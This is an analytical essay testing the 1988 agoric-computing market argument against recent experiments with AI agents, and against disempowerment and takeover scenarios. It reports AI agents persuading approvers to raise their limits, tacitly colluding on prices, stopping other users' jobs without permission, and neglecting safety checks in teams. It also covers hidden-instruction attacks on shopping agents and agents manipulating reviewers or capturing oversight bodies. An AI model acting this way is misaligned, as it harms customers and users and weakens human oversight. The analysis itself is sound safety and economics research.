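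An AI can also gain access by persuading the person who approves it. If Ana's assistant convinces her to raise its limit from £200 to £5,000, the capability it receives is valid and the security system has worked correctly, although Ana may be worse off. An AI much more persuasive than a human could gain a great deal of access this way.

Lawful purchases raise a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 assistants may each spend £200 a week. If they run on the same model and all decide to buy shares in one small company, they can spend £2 million in a week without any of them exceeding its limit. Someone who controlled all their budgets could cap the total, but in a decentralized system nobody does. The escrow contract of 2013 would complete each purchase correctly. Preventing this kind of harm takes laws, oversight or AIs with good values, which strong barriers were supposed to make less necessary.

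### Using AI to build the defenses

Supporters of capability security can reply that AI will also help people write and verify secure software. This is a good argument, partly because a small, well-tested program can check a proof even when finding it is extremely hard. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement being proved.

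TACIT provides some of the best recent evidence. Scala's system for tracking capabilities is experimental, so models have seen few examples of it. On the customer service tasks, between 0.3% and 7.9% of their pieces of code needed another attempt, and the models usually succeeded within one or two more tries. However, they worked inside a framework of about 1,000 lines that its designers regard as trusted. The results show that AIs can write code that obeys a secure system's rules, which is easier than building the system.

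*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends Scala's capability tracking and includes a safety proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers a mathematical model of the language, so a compiler bug could still let unsafe code through.

Defenders are also using AI to find mistakes in existing systems. In July 2026, AISI described using leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered approved defenders a model that answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for its standard model. Finding mistakes this way is useful, but defenders have to find and fix nearly all of them, while an attacker may need only one.

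Verified software would change those odds, so AI could contribute most by proving the correctness of the parts that seL4's proofs still assume are correct, such as its start-up code and device drivers, and then of the programs that run on top. Companies would also have to replace the insecure systems they already use, and attackers can exploit those systems until they are replaced.

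## Experiments with AI agents that trade and work in groups

Secure software can keep an AI agent within its permissions, but the agent may still trade badly or fail to cooperate. In 1988 Miller and Drexler predicted that markets would prevent much of this, because simple traders would reach efficient prices, reputation would reward good service, and competition would favor cooperative programs over predatory ones. Researchers can now test these predictions on language models, which can bargain, set prices and divide up work.

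*Beyond the Sum* (2025) proposes building payment and identity systems that AI agents can use, and argues that market forces will then unlock the agents' potential. It doesn't test how agents behave when they trade.

### Prices in a double auction

The 1988 case for prices relied partly on Vernon Smith's laboratory auctions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated one of Smith's 1962 designs with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, all running on the same model, could each trade one unit per round. The highest price a buyer could profitably pay ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps, as did the lowest price a seller could profitably accept. Each agent had access to its own limit and the offers so far, but not to the other agents' limits.

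In theory, the price should settle at $2.00. The buyer willing to pay the most and the seller willing to accept the least then gain $2.50 between them, the next pair gains $2.00, and so on, for a total of $7.50 per round. Struski and colleagues ran the five-round market ten times with each model. In the table, the spread is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Average price, round 5 | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
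|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's human subjects | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not given |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices converged steadily, as the humans' did, and they were still about three times as scattered as the humans'. The larger GPT-5.4 missed a third of the possible gains, or about $2.50 in the last round. Its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time without closing the deal. If a buyer offers $1.50 and a seller asks $2.50, closing the gap this way takes 100 turns, and a round had at most 300.

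Programs with very simple rules had come close to full efficiency in earlier double auctions, so Miller and Drexler were probably right that trading takes little intelligence. But more intelligence doesn't guarantee better trading, because a clever trader may hold out for a better price and lose the deal. The agents had instructions to maximize profit but no guidance on weighing a better price against the risk of no trade, so different instructions might have helped. Five rounds is a short test, though it was long enough for Smith's subjects.

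### Sellers that avoid price wars

Prices also track costs only if sellers compete, and language models often don't. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each copy received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The copies could not communicate, and they were instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

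Prices nevertheless stayed well above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers keep prices there without an agreement. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. With instructions that included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the price averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit again instead, and with that wording the newer GPT-5.2 still averaged 1.79 in a rerun in February 2026.

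*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four firms, and the profits in that market show why a seller might avoid cutting its price. If all four firms charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 while its rivals earn 0.08. But if the rivals respond and everyone ends up at the competitive price of 1.33, they all earn 0.08. Compared with staying at the monopoly price, the firm that cut its price first gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period.

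Only 239 of the about 88,000 sentences in GPT-4's written plans mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted their runs from earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table includes seven of the eleven combinations. A profit score of 0% means firms earned the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

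| Models running the four firms | Profit score | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

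The GPT firms earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A low profit score therefore doesn't always mean customers got a good deal. Mixing different models didn't reliably help customers. Markets with both Gemini and Claude came closer to monopoly profits than markets with only one of them. The market with one of each model was nearly competitive, but its difference from the single-model markets was not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

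Some of these high prices may reflect inertia more than strategy. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Struski and colleagues warn that high prices are weaker evidence of collusion if language models often fail to find the competitive price. The experiment with replaced plans is better evidence, because it changed the agents' reasoning and then measured the effect. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes research, cited by Lee, on German gas stations, whose margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

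Miller and Drexler proposed building software markets without protection against monopolies and observing the results. These experiments did roughly that on a small scale, and the sellers often kept prices high. In *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of models chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee, an instruction not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

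### Whether competition would spread cooperation

The GPT-4 sellers behaved much like TIT FOR TAT, the program that Miller and Drexler used to explain how cooperation spreads. Fish and colleagues found that they tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after an increase. Such reciprocity encourages honest dealing between a buyer and a seller, but between two sellers it can keep prices high at the customers' expense.

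Selection might benefit customers, however. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, and its partners took many of its customers by charging a few cents less. If owners replaced their least profitable agents with copies of the most profitable ones, the less cooperative DeepSeek agents would spread. All-DeepSeek markets had a profit score of only 24%, so prices would probably fall.

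This is a guess about what selection would do, because the same agents stayed in Lee's markets throughout. The 1988 prediction was about a population in which successful programs multiply, and neither pricing experiment included that. The prediction also assumed rules against theft and forged trademarks. Agents in the simulated markets could not break such rules because they could only name prices.

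### Shopping and bargaining through agents

Buying is harder when sellers differ in quality. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with live music, at the lowest price. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received proposals and paid in simulated money.

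When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Lengthening the list from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total gain by about 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

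Agents also accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. A restaurant selling to such agents may gain more by answering quickly than by cooking better food. Hayek's argument requires buyers to respond to differences in price and quality, but these agents often stopped looking before they learned what the differences were.

The same experiments tested how agents responded to fake awards, invented customer reviews and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while GPT-4o and some smaller models sent more money to the dishonest businesses. This is a good sign that newer models can resist false reputations, but no business in the test could earn a true one, because the market was static and agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. An agent that ignores all praise would do well in this test but fail to reward a restaurant that deserved its reviews.

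In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees AI agents that bought and sold real belongings for them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting the less powerful Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

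People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

This is a problem for reputation, which can reward good service only if somebody can recognize it. Anthropic could measure the difference because the same goods went on sale several times with different agents, but an ordinary customer who sells a bicycle once can't make that comparison. The reputation services that Miller and Drexler imagined could make it, but someone would have to pay for it.

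Agents that deal with the same customers for longer face other difficulties. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded Claude to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run such a business. By December 2025 newer models and tools had made the shop profitable, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that manipulation by humans was still a significant problem.

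These experiments leave the expectation about reputation largely untested, because the simulated market had no history and Project Deal took place among colleagues who had other reasons to treat one another well.

### Separate agents for separate users

Many agents will share resources without buying or selling anything. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a team of agents, one for each user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each. Earlier tests of cooperation, such as GovSim and CoopEval, scored payoffs in games, whereas these agents had practical jobs for particular people. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could exchange messages.

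| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (4 to 16 agents in the team) | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A software release deadline (4 agents) | Value of changes included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar (17 to 52 agents) | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

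In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honored a user's special request about twice as often as the team did. Team members usually sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

The computing budget is the most interesting case for agoric computing because it is a commons, much like the processor time in the 1988 example of a round-robin scheduler. The users needed more than the budget allowed, and nobody owned a share of it. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

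Encapsulation would prevent this interference, since an agent couldn't stop another user's job without a capability to it. But runs with interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the stopped jobs were less important. In an agoric system, the owner of an urgent job could instead pay the owner of a minor one to give up its share. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test payments, so their results are evidence of the problem Miller and Drexler described but provide little evidence about whether prices would solve it.

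Most of the remedies they did test were ways of directing the agents. Adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value made the team outperform the single agent with four and eight users, but not with 16. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the clinic team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. When software blocked the personal assistants from placing an order until they had read their messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% from retrying alone.

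More communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them.

Copies of the same model may also make the same choice when they need to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could finish eight jobs only if at least six of them chose one resource and at least two chose another. In one test, each agent in a group received a different random number. For one model, this hardly changed how many agents chose each resource overall, but it changed the mix within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs. A price alone might not lead identical agents to choose differently, because when one resource becomes expensive, they may all switch to the other.

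### Safety when nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also divide its work so thoroughly that nobody checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this exercise if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The agents had to choose between the two goals. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that stayed within the budget could treat at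 most 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 points for the other two models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How safely a model works alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

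Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often explained the problem away or left it alone because it was outside their assigned part.

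The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did, in percentage points. The last column gives an estimate of how much of that improvement came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
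| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making all the programmers more cautious about their own parts. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

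Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible explanation for the gap, but it is less certain than the gap itself. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded who had tested or fixed what. It had to quote evidence for each judgment, but it also had access to each run's outcome and may have been biased toward finding neglect in the runs that went badly. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap on the news task. Every team consisted of Claude models, and teams of other companies' models might behave differently.

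The safety lead worked by crossing the boundaries that encapsulation is supposed to protect, which is easy to arrange when one company owns all the agents. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace that forms on its own may not have a team lead. If the agents belonged to different owners, each owner would have to agree to let the lead inspect or change its agent's work, and someone would have to pay for the lead's time.

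## Whether the market argument supports claims about safety

A market of AI agents could be dangerous even if every price were right. Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that markets would put computing resources to good use. The Foresight Institute's plan also depends on AI being safe, meaning that AIs don't seriously harm people who never accepted the risk, and on humans keeping their standing among AIs that may be far more capable.

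*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes losing that standing as losing meaningful influence over civilization's direction, which could happen even while humans remained numerous and prosperous. The loss would be permanent if they also had no realistic way to regain that influence.

### Mechanisms, models and analogies

An argument about markets inside computers may carry over to AI in the wider world if the same mechanism works in both. A reader can test this by listing the conditions that produce the result inside the computer and checking whether each one holds outside it. If they all do, the argument applies directly, without relying on the comparison. The 1988 rule for caching passes this test because it holds for any agent that pays for memory and processor time, whether a ten-line program or a language model.

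If only some of the conditions hold, the software market is a partial model, and it can support only conclusions that rely on those conditions alone. If none of them hold, the comparison is a mere analogy, and removing it leaves no reason for the conclusion. Analogies can still suggest what to investigate, but they should be trusted only provisionally, much as *Markets and Computation* recommended importing economic models into computing "at least on a trial basis".

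The 1988 premises do unevenly on these tests:

| 1988 premise | Bearing on safety | Bearing on human standing | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge is scattered | The people who notice dangers are scattered too | People know a lot about their own needs | Mechanism |
| Prices condense that knowledge | Only for harms that somebody has to pay for | Only for needs with money behind them | Partial model |
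| Simple programs can trade | None, since a dangerous AI may trade well | None, since AI traders may outbid people | Nothing |
| Human users supply the money | Rewards what users want, even if it endangers others | Holds only while humans do most of the spending | Partial model |
| Reputation rewards honest sellers | Works for faults that customers can detect | Weaker if the seller understands far more than the buyer | Partial model |
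| Nobody can take things by force | Assumes much of what safety requires | Assumes that human property is secure | Analogy, except inside secure software |
| Computation need not affect outsiders | False once AIs act in the world | False once AIs compete for land and energy | Analogy |

### The first welfare theorem

Economists have a precise version of the claim that markets use resources well, called the first welfare theorem. It has these conditions:

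- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Everything that anyone cares about has an owner and a price, so there are no externalities.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Everyone would always prefer a little more of something.
- People keep their contracts, and nobody takes goods by force.

Suppose prices settle where supply equals demand, each buyer chooses the best bundle of goods they can afford, and each firm makes as much profit as it can. The theorem is that the result is Pareto efficient, meaning no other possible arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

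To prove this, suppose another arrangement makes Alice better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Alice's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and used the money left over to make themselves better off. The new arrangement would therefore be worth more, at market prices, than everything people own plus all the profits firms make. But firms already make as much profit as they can at those prices, so they cannot produce what the new arrangement requires.

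This proof doesn't depend on who the buyers are or how much each owns. An economy in which one AI owns nearly everything and eight billion people share the rest can be efficient, because giving the people more would leave the AI with less. A single owner that large would probably influence prices, but a million AIs that together own nearly everything might not. The theorem also compares only arrangements that are possible at the same time, so it doesn't imply that people will be as well off as they were ten years earlier.

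### When humans become a minority of customers

*Markets and Computation* claims that computational markets can be not only efficient but also made to serve human purposes by the force of consumer choice, potentially better than anything programmers could plan. Miller and Drexler's reason, given in *Comparative Ecology*, is that people would be the "ultimate source and drain" of funds in a software market connected to the human economy.

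The argument works as long as all the money comes from people, because a program can then earn it only by serving them or by serving another program that does. But the same paper favored programs that keep their earnings and copy themselves. When such a program spends its savings on running more copies of itself, it is a customer in its own right rather than passing along the choice of a person whose question it was paid to answer, and its suppliers have as much reason to serve it as to serve any other customer.

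In this invented example, there are 100 plots of land, and the human share of spending falls from 100% to 5%. Everyone spends all their income, a fifth of it on land and the rest on manufactured goods, which always cost 1 unit each. Humans use the land for food and housing, and AIs use it for data centers and solar panels.

| | Humans do all the spending | Humans do 5% of the spending |
|---|---|---|
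| Total spending | 100 | 4,000 |
| Human spending | 100 | 200 |
| AI spending | 0 | 3,800 |
| Total spent on land | 20 | 800 |
| Price of a plot | 0.20 | 8.00 |
| Plots humans use | 100 | 5 |
| Manufactured goods humans buy | 80 | 160 |

The economy has grown fortyfold, and humans have twice as much money as before. They can buy twice as many manufactured goods but only a twentieth as much land, which may not be enough to feed them. The landowners and farmers all followed prices correctly, and as a result 95 of the 100 plots went to buyers who weren't human.

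The example also shows that humans' share of spending depends heavily on how much land they own. Rent comes to 800 units and humans have only 200 to spend, so they can own at most a quarter of the land. If they had kept all of it, the rent alone would have given them 20% of all spending and the use of 20 plots.

In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots enter the workforce as legal persons and become the world's main producers and consumers. They initially pledge their earnings to charity, but stock markets come to reflect industries in which robots serve robots, and humans become a minority of both customers and voters.

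### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry from markets to culture and government. It argues that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national income goes to labor. If AI does the work instead, employers no longer need people, and people lose the wages that gave them influence as customers. Companies can bring this about just by adopting whatever works better, even if no AI plots against anyone.

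Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The land example involves some of both. Kulveit and colleagues also expect entertainment to be abundant in a world where land and energy are out of reach.

Governments could help by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would only move the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens (the small units of text that language models process), extends the comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.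 That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their citizens are mostly fairly comfortable but have little say in government. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. This supports *Position*'s advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to do so.

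People might instead keep their influence by owning capital, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that the human share of capital would shrink toward zero even if AIs respected human property while accumulating their own. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all capital, and their capital grows by 30% a year while human capital grows by 3%. After about 32 years, humans own only 5% of the total, even though nobody has taken anything from them and their wealth has more than doubled.

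The result depends entirely on the two growth rates. If people can buy shares in the fastest-growing AI businesses, their capital grows as fast as anyone's and their share needn't fall. This works only if AI businesses have human shareholders and the law protects those shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues cite two reasons for doubt. Beren Millidge pointed out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised the possibility that humans would become too weak to defend their property rights.

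Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital, restricting what AIs can own, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI influence to be stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value of the activity it forbids.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, companies automate their management because automated companies act faster, and they then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually the companies that provide materials, building sites, tools and electricity can supply one another, forming a "production web"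 that needs nothing from outside. Critch and Stuart Russell later wrote, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that such companies would have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being.

Critch's term "agent-agnostic" means that the roles in the market explain the outcome better than the particular companies that fill them do. For example, if one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its place.

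One critic argued that a well-behaved company in this story could automate completely, trade within the web and be about as efficient as its rivals, then use its resources as its human shareholders wished. If it worked against them, the critic said, the fault would lie with the AI that ran it, not with competition. Another reader also thought the story implied AIs that were failing to do what their users wanted. That reader accepted that AIs loyal to different users could still do badly as a group, for instance by overusing a shared resource, but thought designers might be able to prevent this.

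The critics are right that competition alone doesn't make a company betray its owners. But loyalty to shareholders protects only people who have shares. A loyal company could still poison a river that its shareholders never visit, or stop growing food for people who can't pay. The production web is therefore most convincing as a story about ownership and externalities, which can happen even if the AIs are loyal.

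Two other papers answer the broader argument about disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a type of corporation, the "A-corp", through which an AI could hold assets. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment, and replies that the gains from automation have to flow somewhere and that an A-corp's human owner would be reluctant to let the AI spend the corporation's assets on the AI's own goals. This is reassuring only if there are many owners and they stay in control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, since mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction or leave AI companies short of customers. But an interruption would change the outcome only if it lasted or led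 to new rules.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Miller and Drexler could assume there were no externalities only because they were describing markets inside a computer. An AI that trades shares, designs bacteria or runs a power station affects people who have no part in its contracts.

The price of a service can reflect very little of the harm it might cause. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from an AI agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so society would be better off without the agent. But if the company has $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is only $100,000, so it will run the agent. Its customers have no reason to pay extra for a safer one if somebody else would suffer the damage.

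Economists' standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for the harm it imposes on others. A tax of $100 million would stop the company, but to set it, the regulator has to know that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If the regulator believes the chance is one in a million, the tax is $1 million and the company goes ahead. Markets are good at pricing things that people trade often, but they provide much less information about a disaster that has never happened, particularly one so large that no insurer could pay for it.

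### Who keeps traders from using force

Miller and Drexler predicted that cooperative programs would win out, but they assumed that theft was already impossible. It would therefore be circular to use their prediction as evidence that AIs won't seize what they want.

The market can't be relied on to provide the missing protection either. Miller and Drexler gave national defense as an example of a public good, which markets undersupply. Protection from powerful AIs is also a public good, so by their reasoning a market would provide too little of it, even though the market depends on that protection.

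Miller and Drexler considered how a software market might acquire better laws. Objects could choose among competing legal environments, and the most attractive environments would spread. They thought this competition would push each environment toward legal scholar Richard Epstein's principle that a government may take property only if it returns benefits of equal or greater value. This is an ingenious way to find rules that suit the participants. But people outside the market don't get to choose, so an environment whose rules ignored harm to outsiders might attract the most AIs.

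Miller and Drexler thought democracy among programs would work worse than a market, because a rule of "one object, one vote" would immediately lead to vast numbers of objects whose only use was to vote. AIs that can copy themselves would raise the same problem, which is a good reason to be careful about giving them votes.

Markets can still help once something other than the market has suppressed force. An AI that earns a lot by trading has something to lose if it breaks the rules, so even imperfect enforcement can work.

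### The best case for the market argument

Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people applies to knowledge of dangers as well as to knowledge of supply and demand. A nurse may notice that a hospital's AI has started giving strange advice to patients with kidney disease, long before any regulator could find this in national statistics. If the hospital can switch to another supplier, it can act on what the nurse knows without waiting for a central decision. Competitors also have a reason to expose the fault, because doing so can win them customers. And if one supplier's AI fails, the others keep working.

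The same mechanism operates in both cases, so this part of the argument is more than an analogy. The protection it gives depends on the kind of harm. Suppose there are ten AI systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm that year is 1 in 100 billion billion. If any one failure is enough, the chance is nearly 10%. Having many systems therefore protects very well against losing an essential service and makes it harder for one owner to become a tyrant, but it protects poorly against harm that a single system can cause, such as the release of an engineered virus.

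Even the favorable number assumes that the systems fail independently, which is unlikely if all ten run on the same model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that a shared failure can look like several successful checks to the person monitoring the systems.

### Designed markets with rules and oversight

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed building the missing rules into markets for AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and distinguishes these markets by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without a change of course, a large and highly permeable sandbox economy will emerge by accident.

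Their main worry about permeability is that trouble among AI agents could spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated traders are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. AI agents could cause something similar in a market that people depend on for food or electricity. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, would provide some insulation. But no single company or government can make the whole economy less permeable, so many would have to cooperate.

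One of the paper's proposals for human standing is to give every user the same starting budget of agent currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division of resources. Suppose two users each start with 100 credits. One user's agent pays 70 for computing time, and the other's pays 60 for access to a database. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither user would prefer the other's purchase and leftover credits to their own.

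Equal budgets would restore the 1988 premise that people supply the money. For that premise to keep holding, new credits would have to keep going to people, and agents could not build up large savings of their own. The system would also have to distinguish real people from fake users, because anyone who could create a thousand fake users would collect a thousand budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, such as an iris scan or confirmation by other verified people. They acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

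*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on danger. It builds on Drexler's account of AI services and considers a "patchwork AGI", in which many agents with limited skills together become able to do anything a person can. General models have since become much more capable on their own, which makes this route to general intelligence less likely. But the paper's proposed rules are also meant for a market of general agents, where they would matter just as much.

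It recommends four layers of protection: a well-designed market, safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Some of the main measures are these:

| Measure | How it would work | What somebody has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on side effects | Agents pay more to add redundant data to a shared database | The size of the harm |
| Bond | An agent loses its deposit if an AI overseer finds it malicious or negligent | Detecting misconduct |
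| Safety certificate | Certified agents can charge higher prices | Making buyers care about the certificate |
| Insurance | Agents in riskier roles pay higher premiums | Estimating the risk |
| Circuit breaker | Unusual activity slows trading or stops it | Setting thresholds that agents can't discover |
| Gated sandbox | Software or people check whatever leaves the market | Finding every way out |

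The first four measures rely on prices and work best against ordinary misconduct. If cheating earns an agent 100 units and overseers catch it one time in five, a bond of more than 500 units makes cheating unprofitable. But a bond does not deter an AI that expects to take over the system holding the bonds.

Certificates have a similar limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careless agents could drive out careful ones. A certificate that lets careful agents charge more would fix this when the buyers are the people at risk. When strangers are at risk, buyers will probably choose the cheaper agent unless the law stops them.

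A sandboxed agent market is valuable only because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. The paper calls this the leakage problem. Important actions could require human approval, but capable agents might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could read.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can see transactions but not what goes on inside a neural network. This helps with tracing fraud or finding out who ordered what. It helps less when the harmful behavior leaves no suspicious record, as in the pricing experiments with GPT-4, where the two sellers kept prices high without exchanging messages.

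All these measures also need a central authority to register agents, keep records and halt trading in an emergency. The paper acknowledges that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, might capture that authority and use its controls as weapons. This danger led the Foresight Institute to prefer mutual checks, and neither DeepMind paper offers a detailed solution to it.

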